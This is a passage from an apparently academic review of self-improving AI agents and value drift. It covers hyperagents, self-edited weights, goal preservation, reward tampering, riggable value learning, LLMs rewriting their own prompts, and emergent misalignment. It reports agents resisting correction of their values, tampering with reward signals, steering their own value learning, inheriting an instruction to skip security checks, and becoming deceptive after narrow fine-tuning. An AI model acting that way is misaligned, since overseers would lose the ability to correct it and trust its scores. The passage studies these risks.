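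| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted one was not statistically significant, but it reached that level without manual adaptation.

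The team also tested more directly whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general. They moved the meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped them from editing themselves any further. In 50 rounds, the original meta agent produced no improvement in the median run. Meta agents from the earlier runs raised the score by 0.620 from the same starting task agent. Moving only the earlier task agents raised it by 0.100.

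The improved meta agents had added useful routines to their own code. One kept a record of scores across versions and a file of conclusions. For paper review, it noted that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, version 64 was better balanced, and version 66 accepted too many, at 94%. It used these notes to write stricter criteria for the next version.

The advantage may be mostly a head start. When the team let the meta agents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 0.640 on mathematics grading and the inexperienced ones 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the process was also fixed. The language model stayed frozen, people chose the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments the agents could not edit how the software picked parent agents.

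An editable procedure can also pass on bad habits. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave hyperagents practice tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks.

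### Editing weights by reasoning

Hyperagents change the code around a frozen language model. Fan and colleagues instead let a model edit its own weights, and the learning rule was whatever reasoning the model did during a session. The best edit raised the 27-billion-weight model's score from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems.

A session starts with a report on the model's failures. The model can then run up to 200 pieces of code on its weights. It can also run itself up to 20 times, to record its internal activity or to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds. In the later sessions, the software tests the finished edit again on problems the model cannot see, and the model then submits or withdraws the edit.

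In one early session, for example, 80.5% of the model's answers hit a tight length limit before finishing, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The model found the direction in which its average internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers. Weakening this direction in the late layers made the results worse. The model then tried layer 8, where it estimated the direction again from 40 answers and removed 5% of it from that layer's output. This edit did better in all three of the model's tests and raised accuracy on the 490 problems to 58.3%.

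The best edit, which was even simpler, added 0.5 to the same setting in every layer of one type. It also left fewer answers unfinished. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the limit. The gains therefore came at least partly from finishing answers before the limit, and they don't show that the model had learned new mathematics.

In the first eight of the later sessions, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times, and two of the submitted edits gave statistically significant gains. Every session began with the original weights, so no improved model went on to improve itself again. Fan and colleagues propose letting improved models do so as a next step, with a person confirming each new version before anyone uses it.

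In a second task, the team overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy and was told only that some values were wrong. It first edited the early layers, which didn't work. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one and found a weight in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the median. Its repair capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy on text problems to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The same repair restored 83% of the original accuracy on image problems. Capping the layer-30 matrix alone would have raised accuracy on the text problems to 55.0%, so the model had found the fault, but capping the other 19 matrices did unnecessary harm.

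Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, saw every test fail, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion model, whose accuracy fell to zero, had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not have revealed a loss. In these few sessions, the larger model was better at designing informative tests and acting on the results.

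### When self-change destroys the ability to learn

Good tests can still mislead an agent that keeps expanding what it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, asked when an agent can change itself and still be sure of learning from a limited number of examples. They divide self-modification into five axes:

| Axis | What the agent changes | Effect on learning |
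|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Its update rule, step sizes or stopping point | Changes how it searches a family of models, but not what is in the family |
| Representational | The family of models it can choose from | Can make learning impossible if the family grows without limit |
| Architectural | Its wiring and flow of information | Matters through the family of models it allows |
| Substrate | The kind of computer and memory it runs on | None between equivalent computers, but a fixed, finite memory can prevent learning |
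| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves changes | Limits which families it can reach |

Their main example is a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It computes a polynomial of the number, such as w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², and picks the class by whether the result is positive or negative. The learner may switch to another update rule or raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever the change looks useful. A new update rule changes only how it searches for good values of w, while a higher degree lets it draw boundaries it couldn't draw before.

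A polynomial of degree d can produce every possible labelling of d + 1 different numbers. If someone labels ten numbers by tossing a coin, a polynomial of degree 9 can match all ten labels and still do no better than chance on the next number. Wang and colleagues measure capacity by VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing data, so a learner that also has some preference for larger models can keep raising it forever.

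Their theorem is about the reachable family, which contains every model the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. With enough examples, the agent can be confident of getting close to the best model in this family, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the family's VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is a finite number K, on the order of K/ε² examples are enough for the agent to be confident that every model's error on the examples is within ε of its true error. If the dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger set of points that the family can label in every possible way, so the labels the agent has seen give it no information about the rest.

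The limit has to cover every model the agent can reach. A family with only one model has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move among infinitely many such families may be able to fit any data.

To stay within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate rule. The agent accepts a change only if it passes both gates:

1. **Validation.** On separate test data, the new model's error must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most that test error could differ from true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
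2. **Capacity.** The new family must lie inside a fixed larger family whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap chosen for m training examples.

Suppose the old model has a test error of 20%, with ε = 2% and τ = 1%. The new model then needs a test error of 15% or less. The old model's true error is at least 18% and the new one's is at most 17%, so the change lowers true error by at least one point. If the best model under the cap has a true error of 10% and the agent starts at 20%, the agent can make at most ten such changes.

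This certainty takes a lot of data, because ε shrinks only with the square root of the number of test examples. Reaching ε = 2% with 95% confidence and a cap of K = 10 would take about 32,500 test examples, leaving out a constant factor. Fan and colleagues' model technically meets the theorem's condition, since its edits can't add weights. But if each of its 27 billion weights takes 16 bits, the only obvious cap on its capacity is K = 432 billion, and it had 3,000 practice problems. Hyperagents can write programs of any length, so they have no such cap in principle.

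An agent whose reachable capacity is unlimited loses the guarantee that more data will eventually correct it, but it may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often learn far better than worst-case bounds predict.

The guarantee also rests on assumptions that suit a classifier better than a robot. Examples must come independently from a source that never changes, and the training and test data must be independent. Error must have an upper limit, and any shortcut for estimating capacity must hold for the whole reachable family. The analysis changes one axis at a time and ignores computing time. The two-gate rule also requires that the agent start under the cap and find the best-fitting model in each family, and that the cap and thresholds be fixed before anyone looks at the test data. A delivery robot breaks the first assumption as soon as it moves, because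 its actions affect what it sees next and the building keeps changing. Wang and colleagues say such cases need different statistical tools, though they expect a limit on reachable capacity to remain relevant.

An agent that could edit the two-gate rule might loosen it to allow a change the rule would otherwise block. Wang and colleagues say that the rule must be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or protected by another rule that preserves the cap through every edit. The last option leads to a regress, since the protecting rule would itself need protection, and they do not claim to resolve it.

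### What has to stay fixed

Every system here that demonstrably improved was measured against a standard it could not rewrite. Gradient descent between lifetimes trained Miconi's networks to reduce a fixed measure of error, the success-story algorithm used a reward that the policy did not define, and people set the scoring for hyperagents and for Fan and colleagues' model. The learning rule could change, but the same standard had to apply before and after the change.

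Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the criteria changed. If the delivery robot starts counting attempted deliveries as successes, its score goes up even though the tenants get no more parcels than before. Its makers can still change the standard for good reasons, but to tell whether the robot has improved, they have to score its old and new versions by the same standard.

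A fixed standard can also be wrong. Roesner and Kohno's hyperagents became less secure while adapting to the tests they were given. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness fell on an outside measure. The tests need to cover whatever people want to preserve, including things nobody is trying to improve.

Showing that the learning rule itself has improved requires a further control, because an agent with a better score may have learned more under the same rule. In their transfer test, Zhang and colleagues gave the old and new meta agents the same starting task agent, the same unfamiliar job and the same 50 rounds, and froze both meta agents during the test.

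## Whether an agent would choose to change its own values

In the systems described so far, people mostly prevented the agent from changing its standard of success. An agent that could edit its own values would have to decide whether to do so. According to a well-known argument, it would usually keep them, because an agent that gives up a goal is less likely to achieve it.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that systems that plan ahead to reach a goal will tend to keep that goal. Suppose a delivery robot could press a button that would make it value sitting in the kitchen instead of delivering parcels. Afterwards it would be satisfied, but no parcels would arrive. The robot has to decide while it still cares about parcels, so its later satisfaction gives it no reason to press the button. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems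 of any design, unless something explicitly counteracts them. This drive follows from planning, so nobody has to build it in. A later version of the argument, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), holds that even a system with many copies of itself usually wants to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's.

The argument relies on Everitt and colleagues' two conditions for harmless self-modification, which are that the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present values. They also model what happens when either condition fails.

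### Three ways to judge the same change

At each step in the model, the agent acts on the world and chooses which utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any utility function, including its current one. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Suppose the delivery robot expects a total of 10 if it keeps its present values. It then finds a command that would replace them with a utility function that gives every situation a 1. By the new values, its future would be worth 100. By the present ones it would be worth 0, because the robot would no longer have any reason to deliver parcels. Its choice depends on how it rates the future and how it expects to act later:

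| Agent | Values it uses to rate the future | How it expects to act later | Keep | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The ones it will have by then | As it now plans | 10 | 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | As it now plans, whatever it changes | 10 | 10 | Could do either |
| Realistic | Its present ones | As its new values would lead it to act | 10 | 0 | Keeps its values |

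Everitt and colleagues define the three agents by the value Q that each assigns to an action. In simplified notation:

Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the average over what the agent might observe, u is the utility function that rates the result, and V is the value of everything that follows. The agent's current policy is π, and πₜ₊₁ is its policy after the change. If the hedonistic agent plans to adopt a new utility function, it rates the future after that change by the new function, while the other two agents rate the whole future by their current function, uₜ.

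A hedonistic agent's best possible plan is to switch to a utility function that always gives 1, since no other plan can total more than 100. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its high ratings, and people might have trouble stopping it.

The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options because it expects to deliver parcels either way. If it happens to switch, it scores 0 by its original values. Designers can easily build an agent like this by treating it as separate from the world, so that its model cannot represent an action that changes the agent itself.

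### What the theorem proves and what it needs

The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will be just as good by the agent's original utility function.

To see why, suppose a possible successor would do worse by the original values after some observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small chance, so choosing that successor would lower its expected total. An optimal agent will therefore choose a different one. The successor it chooses is also optimal by the original values, so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

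A realistic agent can still change itself. For example, it might rewrite its code to run faster, as long as it behaves equally well. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't edit its utility function if it modifies itself only for a definite gain. The later theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

The theorem requires the agent to know what each modification would do and to choose perfectly among its options. It also requires what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence, meaning that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions about the world depend on the modification itself. They treat this mainly as a technical assumption, but it excludes some realistic cases in which others respond to the agent's values. In those cases, an agent that protects its goals may still change its values.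 Suppose the kitchen staff could inspect the robot's code and offered to deliver 20 parcels themselves if it adopted kitchen values. Switching would then be worth 20 by the robot's present values and keeping them would be worth 10, so a realistic robot would switch.

The theorem also covers only changes that the agent selects. In this framework, a standard reinforcement learning agent follows a single policy for its whole life, even though its ratings of actions change as it learns. The delivery robot came to like the kitchen because deliveries there went well, not because it decided to, so the theorem does not rule out such a change. The model also excludes changes that other people make to the agent.

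Even where the theorem applies, stable values are useful only if they were good to begin with. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. It might also modify itself to stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

### Tampering with the reward

An agent can also keep its values but corrupt the evidence about whether it is achieving them. Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and distinguish it from self-modification. Researchers also call it reward tampering when the evidence is a reward signal.

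One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, which depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would type the command, but a realistic one would not, because its successor would stop trying to win and earn less reward.

Suppose the agent could alter the chess program to report a win after every move. Its utility function depends on the reward it receives, so false wins count as much as real ones. If its current utility function assigns 10 to honest play and 100 to tampering, a realistic agent would tamper and leave that function unchanged. Preserving the agent's goal does not prevent tampering, because the goal was always to maximize the reward signal.

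Hibbard's agents have a utility function that refers to their model of the world, so they have no reason to fake their inputs. Hibbard proved that such an agent would not choose to edit the function to make faking worthwhile, even if it could. Designers would still have to specify what the utility function refers to, which can be hard when the agent's model changes, as with the diamond-making machine.

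Everitt and colleagues associate reinforcement learning with the hedonistic agent, because both aim for a high rating at each moment. But an agent trained with reward need not value reward, as the litter-collecting robot illustrated. The prediction of tampering applies most strongly to an agent that plans to maximise the reward signal and understands how to control it.

### How small errors can add up

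No real agent chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens to the theorem when an agent's choices may fall short of the best available total by up to a small amount ε.

Suppose the delivery robot could earn a total of 10 from any point onward, with γ = 0.99 and a margin of error of ε = 1. It considers becoming an agent that will deliver parcels perfectly for 230 steps and then stop forever. The change would lose the full 10 from step 231 onward, but discounted to the start, that loss is only 10 × 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.99. This is within the margin of error, so the robot may accept the change. With γ = 0.9, it could accept a successor that stops after only 22 steps.

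In general, a loss of δ at step t looks like a loss of γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The expected loss at step t can therefore be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially with t. The second is the most that any agent could lose. If the robot made errors of the same size but couldn't modify itself, it would never lose more than 1.

Errors in what the agent knows do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues studied perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low. Such an agent never picks a successor it judges to be worse, so self-modification doesn't add to the damage, though the damage can still be large. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 2 units of utility. If the probabilities it predicts are off by up to 0.001,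 the paper's upper bound on the loss is 18.

These are worst cases, and most agents with such flaws might do much better. In the analysis, the agent can make any modification at any time, and no human corrects it. The decline also matters only to someone who cares about late steps as much as early ones. Measured by the discounted total from the start, the robot that stops after 230 steps has lost less than 1. But the tenants would still want their parcels after that, and designers often add a discount factor only to make planning manageable.

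An agent that knew about its own errors might be more careful about modifying itself. Tětek and colleagues caution that in their model this knowledge may not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

### Steering what one learns to value

Designers seldom know how to specify the right values in advance, so they may not want an agent's values to stay fixed. They might instead build an agent that learns what people want while it works. Everitt and colleagues warn that if this learning changes the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

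Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether a tenant wants a parcel left at the desk or at reception, and each is equally likely. The right place scores 10 points, the wrong one scores 0, and asking subtracts 1. If the robot judges its plans by its current mixture of the two goals, either place scores 5, and asking first lowers the total to 4. If it judges them by the values it will have after hearing the answer, asking first scores 9. The second method gives the robot a reason to learn, but it may also give it a reason to influence the answer.

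Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed this problem with the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent recommends. The banker's goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor's goal yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable, because the agent's actions change which reward function it can expect to learn.

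A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world. This would be the case if the parents were certain to give the same answer but the child didn't know what it was. The child would then learn the same fact from either parent and couldn't affect it.

A process can be unriggable but still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward function so that it favours the opponent. This doesn't change the odds, since the function will still favour white half the time and black the other half. But the agent gains, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

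Riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a loss of reward under every goal it might adopt. If asking the mother reduced the child's reward by 1 whatever the child's career, the child would still ask her, since 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from becoming a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent sacrifice reward with certainty.

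They also tested the career example on a grid of 12 squares. A simulated robot could collect money or a stethoscope, and could visit a parent first. Every move cost 0.1. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and valued the two careers equally if it asked neither. The team took the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared the standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal was whatever it would have learned by going straight to the mother:

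| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent could already predict the mother's answer, but it walked to her so that the answer would count. In the second, it avoided both parents because either would have told it to become a doctor, and took the money instead. In the third, it asked the father because he was nearer.

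The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but designers must first choose a default course of action for the agent to imagine and define exactly what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so letting people correct an agent's values also gives the agent a way to steer those values.

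### Language models that rewrote their own instructions

Two experiments published in 2026 let language models revise written statements of their own values. The first, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), gave six models from mid-2024 to late 2025 control of their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation.

Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt or discard it. It could also declare that it had finished. One instruction left the model free to do whatever it liked, another asked it to make itself happier, and the last asked it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. With three runs for each combination of model and instruction, there were 54 runs. Most had a limit of 20 versions. The table shows how many runs ended because the model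 declared itself finished:

| Model | Free choice | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
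| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. Opus discarded 71.6% of its drafts and GPT-4o only 3.6%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped. With only three runs in each cell, one different outcome would shift a cell's rate by 33 percentage points. Grok's three unfinished runs ended early, at version 18 or 19, because they reached the context length limit.

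The models shared some stated values. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first version onward. Helpfulness fell just short because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. No model wrote a prompt that included deception, manipulation or power as a value. In one run, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

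The prompt's wording was less stable than this suggests. A keyword count covered four groups of terms, for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one group present in the prompt was missing from a later version.

A more serious limitation is that these results describe only the text of the prompts. To test whether changing the text changed the answers, Stroganov took questions that five of the models had used in their own tests and had each model answer them under an older and a newer prompt. The same model then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. GPT-4o found the answers indistinguishable in all 20 comparisons, so its many revisions seem to have made no difference it could detect. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer eight times and the newer one's three times, with seven undecided. Opus preferred the newer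 prompt's answer seven times out of ten, mostly when the older prompt was the empty one it had started with. If 100 revisions could leave the answers effectively unchanged, a stable list of values in the prompt is weak evidence of stable values in behaviour.

The common core doesn't show that the models were protecting their goals, either. Each model's weights stayed frozen, so the same trained model wrote every version of its prompt. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without letting them revise anything, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's. The stable values probably came from training and would have reappeared in the prompts whether or not the models wanted to preserve them.

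One result suggests that the stated aims were easy to displace. On average, 99% of the prompts mentioned the user when the task was to become better, but only 31% did when the task was to become happier. A model trying to protect a goal of serving users might have kept mentioning them. But the models had been told to think about themselves, so the drop could equally be a sign of obedience.

### Coding agents that revised their values

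The second experiment, in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), measured performance. A coding agent built on Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. It kept its code and notes between sessions but had no memory of earlier conversations. At the start of each session, it read a file that included a short statement of values.

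The team based four such statements on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The one for openness was an instruction to prefer bold changes, and the one for conservation was an instruction to reuse proven approaches. The other two expressed self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For comparison, some agents got no values and others got unrelated text of similar length. The team ran each version ten times on each task.

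When the value statements were fixed, agents given openness values scored higher across six coding tasks than agents given no values, and agents given conservation values scored lower. The agents also wrote different kinds of programs. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, all ten openness runs used more flexible search methods, while all ten conservation runs kept to a method that worked column by column.

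The team then repeated the polygon task but let agents edit their value statements in every session and carry the edits forward. Safety rules in the same file stayed fixed. These are the average final scores on test cases the agents had not seen, with the probability p of a difference at least this large if revision had no effect:

| Starting values | Fixed | Open to revision | p |
|---|---|---|---|
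| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | 0.009 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | 0.045 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | 0.533 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | 0.154 |
| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 | 0.497 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | 0.803 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 60,383 points to 20,391. The best starting values lost about 2.6% of their score, and the worst gained about 4.9%. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to design the values. The drop in score for openness fits this conclusion, but revision also partly repaired a statement that people had written. Both changes narrowly miss the threshold of about p < 0.008 that a strict statistical correction for six comparisons would require. The team tested revision on only one task.

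The scores converged, but the values may not have. In a preliminary reading, the team found that most revised statements had become highly specific to the task and several times their original length. The agents may have added similar practical advice to every file until it outweighed the original statement. A long statement could still contain the original preference for bold or cautious changes.

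These statements guided choices that the task left open, such as whether to replace an algorithm or adjust it. The agent's objective was still a high score, and it had instructions not to change the scoring. If the agent treated the statement as a means to that score, a realistic agent could rewrite it without giving up its goal. The experiment therefore doesn't count against Omohundro's argument. It would do so only if the agent had treated openness or conservation as an end in itself, and nothing in the design shows that it did.

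Both experiments are more relevant to the theorem's assumption that the agent chooses well. A perfect optimiser with score as its goal would have left the openness statement alone or replaced it with something better. GPT-5.1 likewise adopted prompts that produced answers it later judged to be worse. Stroganov examined 631 notes and explanations that models wrote while trying to become better, and found none in which a model considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. These agents approved changes to themselves on poor evidence, the kind of error that Tětek and colleagues showed could grow. Neither experiment shows that it grew, since Liang and colleagues' runs lasted only 15 sessions and GPT-4o's 101 versions seemed to make no difference to its answers.

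## Measured value drift in language-model agents

The models in those experiments were allowed to rewrite their stated values. Values can also shift as a side effect of training or of the notes an agent keeps about its work. Researchers look for this drift by repeating questions, counting how often a model refuses harmful requests, and comparing an agent's behaviour at successive stages of its learning.

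### What the tests can miss

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at regular points in training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to measure the model's position. Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages between the start and end of a training phase. Drift time is the fraction of the phase that passes before the average comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.50 over 1,000 training steps, and nearly all of the rise comes in the first 100, the magnitude is 0.20 and the drift time is about 0.1.

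These answers are stated positions, which can differ from what a model does when it has to choose. Refusal tests measure behavior more directly. Researchers give the agent a set of harmful requests and record its refusal rate and its attack success rate, which is the share of requests it carries out. An agent that refuses less often may care less about harm, which would clearly be a change in values. But it may instead have stopped checking for danger or learned an output format it used to get wrong, and neither of these is clearly a change in values.

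Testing an agent at successive stages shows whether a change came gradually or suddenly, but each stage adds another round of testing, and some researchers use only ten questions per stage. Another language model usually judges the answers, so the results also depend on which model is the judge and where the researchers set the threshold for a bad answer. Comparisons are cleaner for agents with frozen weights, because a researcher can run the same task with and without the agent's notes.

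### Opinions picked up during fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues followed four models with 3 to 8 billion weights through fine-tuning. Training a 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

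The datasets explain the difference. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they did not intend to teach these opinions.

Developers often follow this with preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this rarely changes a model's values, because the two answers in a standard pair usually differ in style rather than stance. Their abortion results fit this conclusion, since three training methods raised support by only 0.05 to 0.11. On climate change, however, two of the methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, both larger than the change in the model's views on immigration after training on Alpaca.

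The team then built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, training with DPO raised the model's support by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift. DPO changed the model less when the preferred answers contradicted the model's existing opinions.

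All of this training happens before release, so it counts as design rather than lifetime learning. But an agent that keeps updating its weights after release goes through the same kind of training, with data that nobody has checked for the opinions it contains.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

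Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report the newest large test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test items from the same domain as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will unsurprisingly give more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control copy on the same prompts with good answers. The control copies hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shift in the other copies.

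If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always shows the behaviour. For a model that already gave deceptive answers 60% of the time, a shift of 0.425 would raise the rate to 77%. These are the averages over the 13 datasets:

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
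|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because a less capable model gives more wrong answers of every kind. The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, shifted least, but neither result shows that newer models are immune to drift. Gemma-4 still became considerably more deceptive. Qwen3.8 may have shifted little because the team trained it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and, in 48 of this model's 64 layers, left an important pathway untouched.

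Average refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 percentage points in any model, so a refusal test alone could have missed much of the shift. The original test for emergent misalignment, a set of eight open questions, also missed some of it. Scores on those questions tracked the overall shift well, but among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced an average score of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

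Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and reports that larger models are more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights. They also trained each combination only once, so they could not check whether a shift would recur. In both studies, the effect varied greatly between models.

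*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models master their task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Early stopping is harder to apply to an agent that learns for as long as it works, because its training has no obvious stopping point.

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a way of speaking and behaving, that the model had already learned from human writing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this view. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, which fits the idea that the disposition was already partly there. If so, fine-tuning mostly gives more weight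 to values the model could already express, rather than adding new ones. Other researchers think the model infers a harmful intent from the training data, and no experiment has yet settled which explanation is right.

The changed behaviour can also stay hidden. The persona paper cites work on three methods for preventing emergent misalignment. The methods reduced it, but some misalignment remained that appeared only in certain contexts, and harmless prompts could trigger it. A model that shows no misalignment on ordinary questions may therefore still be misaligned.

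### Agents that train themselves

In emergent misalignment, someone supplies bad examples. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agents that improve themselves can go wrong without such examples, a failure it calls misevolution. It tests agents that update their weights, memories, tools or workflows.

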